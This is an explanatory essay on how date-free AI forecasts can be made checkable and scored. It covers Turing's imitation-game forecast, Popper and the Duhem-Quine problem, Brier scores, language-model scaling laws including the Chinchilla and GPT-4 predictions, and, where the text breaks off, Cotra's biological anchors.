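# Checkable forecasts about AI without a fixed date: conditions, mechanisms and scoring

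## What makes a forecast checkable, with or without a date

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will do and what effects they will have. The most familiar kind is the date-bound forecast, which says that an event will or will not happen by a stated date. Other forecasts have no date. A conditional forecast says what will happen if some condition holds. An order forecast says which of two events will happen first. Some forecasts say that a particular method will never accomplish a particular task. Any of these forecasts can turn out wrong, but whether anyone can tell depends on the wording and on rules that people agree on before the result is known.

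### Turing's forecast of 1950

An early forecast by the British mathematician Alan Turing includes both a date and a resource. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and must decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) to play this game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

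The date is the easy part of Turing's forecast to check, and he got it wrong. At the end of the century, programs were still competing for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the imitation game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they had come nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged. Unsubtle questions exposed all of them.

The outcome Turing forecast did arrive, about a quarter of a century late. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports five-minute games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular human character. Without those instructions the figure fell to 36 per cent, so interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, still below Turing's 70 per cent. The researchers were looking for something stricter,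 a machine that people pick as often as they pick a real person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the 70 per cent and the five minutes belong to Turing's forecast and were never the criteria for passing his test. The test is whether interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man imitates a woman.

Small changes in wording can change the result a lot. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, fooled one interrogator in 37 games. The players and setting also differed from those in San Diego, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. In a fifteen-minute version of the San Diego experiment, interrogators identified GPT-5 correctly in only 41 per cent of games. Turing knew that the terms mattered. In a 1952 radio discussion, described in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing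 Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he gave "at least 100 years" for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred. This second forecast, which sets a harder outcome, is still open.

The memory figure is a different sort of claim, that someone *could* write a good enough program of that size. Turing based it on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the low end and thought that only a small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking. By 2000 an ordinary desktop computer had a hard disk many times larger than Turing asked for, so hardware was not the obstacle. But fifty years without such a program do not refute the claim that one could be written, and neither do the recent successes. LLaMA-3.1-405B, a model from Meta that interrogators took for human in 56 per cent of the San Diego games, has 405 billion parameters,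 the adjustable numbers that training sets. At the usual sixteen bits each, they take up some 6,500 times Turing's figure, but a far smaller program might still do the job.

Turing came close to a version that could fail. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job. He then proposed a quicker method, which was to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. His calculation could be recast as a conditional forecast: if a team puts three thousand working years into a program for a machine of this size, the program will reach the 70 per cent mark. The forecast would be wrong if a team did that work and the program fell short. If no team ever tries, the forecast is void, meaning that it isn't scored because its condition was never met.

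### Popper on refutation and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this kind of asymmetry. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "All As are X" amounts to "no A fails to be X", so one genuine exception refutes it, but no number of agreeing cases proves it. One example would prove a bare claim of existence, such as Turing's memory claim, but no search, however long, would refute it.

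Popper's favourite contrast was between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which most physicists of the day had reason to think improbable, and the observations of 1919 could have sunk it. No human behaviour whatever, Popper thought, could contradict psychoanalysis. He also asked for the criteria of refutation in advance, with agreement on which observations would mean that the theory has failed. (The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later replied that Freud had in fact named observations that would refute him. Even this defence accepts Popper's standard.)

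It can take work to find out what a statement about AI rules out. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a mathematical argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This argument allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it hardly constrains the future, although it seems at first to rule out advanced AI.

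Popper also distinguished conditional scientific predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, of the form "Y will take place". Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they combine conditional predictions, derived from laws, with the statement that the conditions hold. This works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system very nearly is. Human society is none of these, and Popper concluded that nobody can prophesy revolutions the way astronomers prophesy eclipses.

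Many dated AI forecasts share the structure of the eclipse forecast but lack its foundations. Armstrong and his co-authors describe an expert who predicts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of ability, and who estimates the year from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The conditional prediction rests on the expert's judgement. Moore's law is a trend, and Popper warned that a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

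Popper pushed this too far when he concluded that trends cannot support predictions. Moore's law supported good ones for decades, and Armstrong and colleagues call it a highly successful model even though nobody agrees on why it worked. Popper's second argument has more force for AI. History depends on what people learn, and no society can predict its own future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. Armstrong and his co-authors similarly distinguish "grind", where steady effort brings a result on a fairly predictable schedule, from "insight", where someone has to have a new idea. How much computing hardware the world will build depends mostly on grind. If AI also needs new ideas, a dated forecast has to include a guess about when they will come, whereas a conditional forecast can make them a condition without predicting when it will be met.

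### Blaming a side assumption

When something happens that a forecast ruled out, the forecaster can still blame a side assumption instead of the theory behind the forecast. No theory yields a prediction without assumptions such as that the instruments work, that nothing else interferes, and that the test measures what people think it measures. When the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

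The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where a new one must be. Galle looked there and found Neptune. Popper counted this as a severe test that Newton's theory passed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had seen nothing, and answered that astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt blocking the view before they blamed the theory. Leverrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, predicting a planet that nobody ever found, but this time Newton's theory was at fault. Blaming a side assumption is therefore only sometimes right, and nobody could have told these two cases apart when the anomalies first appeared.

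When a forecast about an AI test fails, the forecaster can often blame the way the test was run. Suppose someone forecast that GPT-4.5 would pass for human as often as real people do. When it passed 36 per cent of the time, they could blame poor instructions, and they would be right, since instructions to play a character raised the figure to 73 per cent. But the same excuse is available for every model that fails any test, because there is always another set of instructions to try. A forecaster can rule out this excuse beforehand by writing the assumption about instructions into the condition ("with the best instructions that a team finds in a month"). No forecaster can list every assumption, though, so someone still has to judge the cases that the wording missed.

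Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, because people reach both by agreed rules and both can be mistaken. Lakatos objected that science might reject a true theory because of such a mistake. This worry is smaller for forecasts, because the verdict, or resolution, settles only whether the stated outcome occurred under the stated rules, not whether the theory behind the forecast is true.

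### Types of AI prediction and the parts of a conditional one

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh sort predictions about AI into four types. The first type, timelines and outcome predictions, gives dates for milestones, as Turing did. Scenarios are predictions of what will happen if certain circumstances come about; their example is that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run will cause mass unemployment. Plans are claims that carrying out a given plan will achieve a given goal, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI. The last type, issues and metastatements, includes claims that some approach cannot work and claims about AI systems in general.

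Scenarios and plans are the conditional forecasts in this scheme. They differ only slightly from the fourth type, because "AI systems of this kind will behave in this way" can be reworded as "if someone builds a system of this kind, it will behave in this way". Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had already argued in *How We're Predicting AI* that "if A, then B will happen" is as valid a prediction as a dated one, since anyone who believes it expects a narrower range of futures than before.

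A conditional forecast that people can check has five parts, and the unemployment scenario shows how much work each one takes.

- **Condition.** "Human-level", "easy to copy" and "cheap to run" all need a measure. Cheap might mean that an hour of the system's work costs less than the minimum wage.
- **Outcome.** "Mass unemployment" needs a number and a place, say a jobless rate above 20 per cent in the United States.
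- **Time allowed.** The clock starts when the condition comes true, whatever year that is. Without a limit, a forecaster whose outcome has not appeared can always answer "not yet".
- **Mechanism.** This is the causal account of why the condition should lead to the outcome. Here it would be that employers can copy a worker at the price of the computing, so that wages fall below what people can live on. It also yields earlier signs to look for, such as falling pay in the jobs that are easiest to copy.
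- **Source of resolution.** Someone has to rule on whether the condition and the outcome occurred, here perhaps a national statistics office for the jobless rate and a named panel for "human-level".

The last part can decide the result. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long set of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and his co-authors split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' assessments, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", and in 11 per cent the volunteer judged the statement impossible to classify. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, his score was 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

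### "If" in logic and "if" in probability

In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false. This convention is useful in proofs but bad for forecasts, because anyone could be right about nearly everything by choosing conditions that never occur.

A conditional forecast states a conditional probability, written P(B|A), which is the chance of B among the futures in which A happens. Suppose A is "a company trains a model with a hundred times today's largest amount of computing by next summer" and B is "the model passes a certain exam". A has a 10 per cent chance, and the forecaster gives B a 20 per cent chance if A happens. The logician's "if A then B" is false only if A happens and B does not, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It is therefore 92 per cent likely to count as true, although the forecaster thinks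 the model would probably fail the exam. By the same arithmetic, "if A then not B" is 98 per cent likely to count as true. Only the conditional probabilities, 20 per cent for B and 80 per cent for not B, add up to 100 and express what the forecaster expects. This is also why scorers usually void a forecast when its condition fails, instead of counting it as a success.

A high probability of B given A does not imply that A causes B. Serious AI accidents might be more common in countries that have just passed strict AI laws only because governments pass such laws when dangerous systems are already in use. A forecaster could rightly assign a high probability to an accident where such a law has just passed without thinking that the law does any harm. Readers who want to know what would happen if they *brought about* the condition also need the mechanism.

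### Five forms without a date

Date-free forecasts about AI mostly take one of five forms, and each can fail in its own way.

| The forecast depends on | Typical wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An input | If developers put in this much, performance will be about this | They put it in and performance lands outside the stated range |
| An order | A will come before B | B comes first |
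| A threshold | Once a measure passes this level, the chance of Y is p | Past that level, Y happens much more or less often than p |
| A limit of a method | Method M will never do task T | One system built by M does T |
| An endpoint | If people do A, it ends in Z, whatever the route | People do A and it ends some other way |

The input form is the easiest to test, since developers can supply the input and repeat the trial. An order forecast stays open until one of its two events happens. Claims about the limit of a method resemble scientific laws as Popper described them, because one exception refutes them and nothing can prove them. Most disputes about these claims are over whether the exception really counts as a case of that method. An endpoint forecast may give observers very little to check before the end.

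### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast was part of the outcome he predicted for interrogators. He expressed his own confidence only as "I believe", without a number, so there is no way to measure how wrong he was about the date. A probability forecast includes that number, but a single case can't refute it, because someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance has allowed for the possibility that it won't happen.

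Checking stated probabilities requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten events given a 70 per cent probability happen. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

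Suppose ten forecasts come due and seven of the events happen. A forecaster who said 70 per cent every time averages (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 100 per cent every time averages 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 per cent every time. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't. Someone who gave 90 per cent to those seven and 10 per cent to the other three would average 0.01.

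Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70 per cent would do best to report 100.

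Averages like these mean little until a fair number of forecasts have been resolved. Weather forecasters get a result every day, but someone who makes a single large forecast about AI gets one result, perhaps after decades. A score of 0.49 on that forecast could come from poor judgement, or from an event that really had a 70 per cent chance and did not happen.

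## Predicting a model's performance from its training compute

The best-tested conditional forecasts in AI concern the training of language models. They estimate a model's average prediction error from the amount of text and compute used to train it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. The forecasts need no date because a run of 10^24 operations should end with the same error in 2026 as in 2030, provided that developers use the same methods and the same kind of text. Researchers call the formulas behind these forecasts scaling laws, but they are curves fitted to experiments, and theorists still disagree about why they hold.

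### The power law and its floor

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3, or about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 7 at a loss of 2.

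The loss falls as compute grows, roughly along this curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with it. E is the irreducible loss, or floor. No reader, however good, can know which name will follow "My sister is called", so some loss remains at any level of compute. The amplitude A sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve approaches it. To make a forecast, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes, developers train some small pilot models, estimate the three constants from them, and read the loss off the curve at a larger C. (*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends holding back some of the pilots to check the fit.)

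For example, a team might train three pilot models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, to predict the loss of a model trained with a thousand times the compute of the largest pilot.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 1.200 |
| 10^20 | 2.640 | 0.840 |
| 10^21 | 2.388 | 0.588 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 2.002 | 0.202 |

The loss fell by 0.36 and then by 0.252, which is 0.7 times as much. If each further tenfold increase in compute brings 0.7 times the previous drop, the remaining drops add up to 0.252 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.588, and the floor is 2.388 − 0.588 = 1.80. The exponent is about 0.155, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.7. After three more tenfold increases, the loss would be 0.588 × 0.7³ = 0.202 above the floor, so the forecast is 1.80 + 0.202 = 2.00.

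Leaving out the floor makes the forecast too low. A plain power law through the last two pilots gives 1.77 at 10^24, which is below the floor, so no model can reach it. The same error occurs with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the smaller models of Pythia, a public family of language models, and used them to predict the performance of the larger ones. Without a floor, the curve put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 too low. Adding the floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

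The floor is also hard to estimate. If the third pilot had come out at 2.400 instead of 2.388, half a per cent higher, the same steps would give a floor of 1.92 and a forecast of 2.06. A small error in the pilot result becomes an error five times as large in the forecast, and that error grows with the distance of the extrapolation.

### How to divide the compute between model size and text

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats this choice as the core of the subject. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Doubling the number of parameters within the same budget therefore means halving the number of tokens.

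*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of these trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that developers should train very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before the loss levels off. It estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text.

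In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each as C^0.5. With ten times the compute, both should be 3.2 times as large. The largest models used to fit this rule had about 16 billion parameters, and the team tested it well beyond that size by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but more than four times the text. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over seven points more than Gopher.

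Hoffmann's law has one term for the limits of the model's size and another for the limits of its text:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's loss formula to data recovered from his paper and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. The formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00 for Gopher, which had 300 billion tokens of text, and 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 for Chinchilla, which had 1.4 trillion. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowered its loss by 0.031, but its smaller amount of text raised it by 0.057. The difference in total loss is only about 1.3 per cent, but by the same formula a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

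Kaplan's advice was a forecast that depended on unstated conditions. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the team had similarly undercounted compute. They also found that the warmup, an opening phase in which the training steps gradually get larger, was too long for the small models, and that the team had not tuned the training settings separately for each size. These two training problems made the small models perform worse than they should have, so increasing model size looked more valuable than it was.

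Hoffmann's team had instead blamed the schedule by which Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate, but both later teams could reproduce Hoffmann's exponent with a constant learning rate. Researchers can solve the Duhem-Quine problem here because they can change one assumption at a time and retrain the small models.

Besiroglu's team found that rounding had biased one of the published fits in Hoffmann's correction, and that the stated uncertainty was far too small. Their refit implies that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.51, where C is training compute. This agrees with the equal split between model size and training data. A further recheck, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also supports Hoffmann's practical advice.

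### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

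GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI called the accuracy high but published only a graph, without stating the size of the error. It also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders cannot check that the model was trained with the amount the forecast assumed. The GPT-4 technical report applies the power law only to "properly-trained" models, so if the loss had come out too high, OpenAI could have blamed the training instead of the power law.

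The team also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, since nobody can measure a pass rate for small models that almost never succeed. It sorted the others into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. For each bucket it fitted the curve

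average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where α and k are positive constants. It registered the predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes four of the others as almost as good. On the easiest bucket GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gave no reason. The formula has no floor, however, and so it pushes every pass rate towards 100 per cent. A few ambiguous problems or faulty checks would be enough to keep a strong model below the curve.

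One task, Hindsight Neglect, reversed its trend. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. The model has to judge from a bet's expected value whether someone was right to take it. For example, a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $500 loses $41 on average, so taking it was a mistake even for someone who won. But in all the worked examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can get every example right by looking only at who won, and then fail the real question.

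OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for the task. A forecast that extended the downward trend would have been wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. Perhaps the middle-sized models had become good enough to pick up the misleading pattern and GPT-4 was good enough to assess the bet correctly, but nobody could have inferred this from the earlier scores alone.

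### Forecasts posted before the run

OpenAI hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become common. Marin, an open project that trains language models, now does this publicly. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi series, records a forecast for the series' largest run, which took 10^23 operations. The final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which the team made using 1/300 of the run's compute. The method also works on data other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle collisions, then tested it on five more models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The law's predictions were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst.

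These percentages make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are. Most of a large model's loss is the floor, which doesn't change, so even a poor forecast can be off by only a few per cent of the total. On the invented curve above, a 1 per cent error in the loss at 10^24 operations is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.8. A 0.2 per cent error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 14 per cent, which is still very accurate.

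Marin's most ambitious forecast is for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters on each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that houses Marin, called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. The prediction can therefore fail only if the model does worse than predicted. A much better result would also show that the extrapolation had missed, but the team could attribute the difference to its improvements.

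Training finished on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) notes a change in the mix of training text partway through. It also reports that two earlier mixture-of-experts runs came within 1 per cent of their loss targets, and that the team avoided very different designs because this evidence would not have applied to them. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from choosing models that are easy to predict. By contrast, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the team had launched an earlier 32-billion-parameter run without much preparation. Its loss repeatedly jumped, and the team had to alter the model midway to finish it.

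A scaling law also applies to only one recipe, meaning the combination of model design, training method and training text. Hall reports that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The reported ratio depends on the text, at 48 on private code, 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematical reasoning. A forecast that "a model trained with 10^23 operations will have this loss" is therefore safe only for developers who keep their recipe, and would soon be too pessimistic for the industry as a whole.

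### Why skills are harder to predict than loss

Much of the difficulty in predicting performance comes from how tests award marks. Suppose an answer has ten independent steps, all of which must be right. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model improves steadily. Marin's team sees this pattern in the Delphi models, whose test scores stay near chance below about 10^21 training operations while the probabilities behind them improve smoothly.

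*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) identifies another complication with multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 35 per cent will choose it if the three wrong answers have about 22 per cent each, but will choose wrongly if one of them has 40 per cent. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change with scale, which the loss on the right answer doesn't show.

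Changes in training methods can also make a forecast unreliable. The small models used to forecast a large model's loss are trained the same way as the large one, but developers then train the large model further to follow instructions or to reason, and a curve fitted before that stage may not apply after it. OpenAI found that this further training made no difference, on average, to GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams. It matters much more for models that learn to reason by long trial and error.

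Test questions can also leak into the training text. A large model can memorise more of them than a small one, so its score may rise above the predicted curve without any gain in skill. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of the results. For the human exams, it calculated scores with and without the questions GPT-4 had seen, and reported the lower one. A forecaster can avoid the problem by testing on private text, as OpenAI did for loss, but then nobody else can repeat the test.

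### Recent forecasts of task scores

The common approach now is to predict a model's loss on the task from its training compute, then predict its score from that loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing data on the second step and found that scores followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who may not know in advance that such a choice matters.

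*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results from predicting accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. In 130 experiments on twelve common tests, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, a simple power law fitted the logarithm of accuracy well as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stayed fixed. Extrapolations to as much as 6.7 times the compute had an average error below three percentage points. However, Marin's loss forecast extrapolated much further, to 300 times the compute, and OpenAI's to 10,000 times.

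*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to extend a model's record of past scores, because some skills level off or decline with scale. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on model families it had not been trained on. But it needs scores from earlier in the model's training. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 used no results from GPT-4's own training run, which is harder but more useful to someone deciding whether to start a run.

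The error figures in these studies may not be directly comparable, because studies can define error differently. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines prediction error as the gap between the predicted and true scores, divided by the true score. If a model scores 20 per cent and the forecast was 22 per cent, the gap is two percentage points and the error by this definition is 10 per cent.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

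In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that a grader marked correct. This once added little to the compute used to train a model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it took 3.75 per cent as much compute as the earlier training on text. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, they want to predict how well the resulting model will perform.

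Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a curve that rises to a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R(C) is the pass rate on test problems after C units of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and R_max, and s is the steepness of the curve. The team compared methods in runs of up to 16,000 processor-hours, about a sixth of its largest run. Curves fitted only to the early part of a run closely matched its final results.

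Khatri's team also found that different methods have different ceilings, so comparing methods requires fitting the whole curve for each rather than relying on early scores alone. Suppose two invented methods both start at a pass rate of 20 per cent, with a steepness of 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and gets halfway from its starting rate to its ceiling in 1,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 70 per cent but takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first method leads by 35 per cent to 30, but after 100,000 hours it trails by 50 per cent to 68.

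*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters learning mathematics, and used it to predict the performance of a model with 72 billion. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage shrank as size increased. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a controlled domain, a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicted how often its first answer would be right afterwards. If this holds more widely, loss forecasts are more informative about skills than the erratic test scores suggest. Both studies used problems with answers that a program can check, but much of the work people want from AI has no such answers.

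### Control over the condition

Forecasters of loss can meet the condition themselves by paying for the compute, so their forecasts are rarely void. The outcome is a number, available within months, that no panel has to interpret. Marin's team also trained several copies of its larger Delphi models from different random starting points, which shows how much of an error is due to chance, a check that isn't possible for the unemployment scenario in the previous section.

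These advantages don't extend beyond the training run. Predicting a year from a scaling law also requires a forecast of how much compute developers will buy, which the biological anchors forecast adds. Scaling laws also don't cover what people will do with the model, including whether companies will replace staff with it, criminals will find it useful, or anyone will want to pay for it.

A developer could predict a model's loss almost perfectly and still not know that the model had learned a dangerous skill, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on some rare piece of laboratory knowledge, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 99 per cent where the previous model gave them 1 per cent. This would lower the loss by about 0.00005. At a loss of 2, an error of 0.2 per cent, as small as the one in Marin's best forecast, is 0.004,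 or nearly ninety times that reduction.

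## The biological anchors forecast: a compute requirement turned into a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report combines an undated forecast, which gives probabilities for how much training compute would be enough with the methods of 2020, with a forecast of how fast spending will grow and hardware and algorithms will improve. For any given compute requirement, the second forecast gives the year when training becomes affordable.

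### Moravec's hardware estimate

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast of human-level AI on computer speed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts his reasoning. Moravec extrapolated from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI around the same time.

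The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early. Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, and Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002. Moravec projected the growth of computing power well, but he was wrong that human-level AI would arrive with the hardware.

Moravec's figure also covered only the computing needed to run a mind, not to train one. Even estimates of that amount differed widely, with Kurzweil estimating in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's number.

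### The anchors and their weights

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence. It is unclear which computing to count, so she used six answers, called the biological anchors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists them in its summary of her report. The last column below adds up the weights, from the anchor that requires the least computing to the one that requires the most.

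| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
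| More than any of these | – | 10% | 100% |

The three neural network anchors, with 65 per cent of the weight, multiply three quantities:

training compute = operations per subjective second × number of training examples × subjective seconds per example

A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second, or three or four words when reading. Cotra based the first quantity on the brain. The second quantity grows with the number of parameters, and she estimated it partly from Kaplan's scaling laws, which Hoffmann's team corrected two years later.

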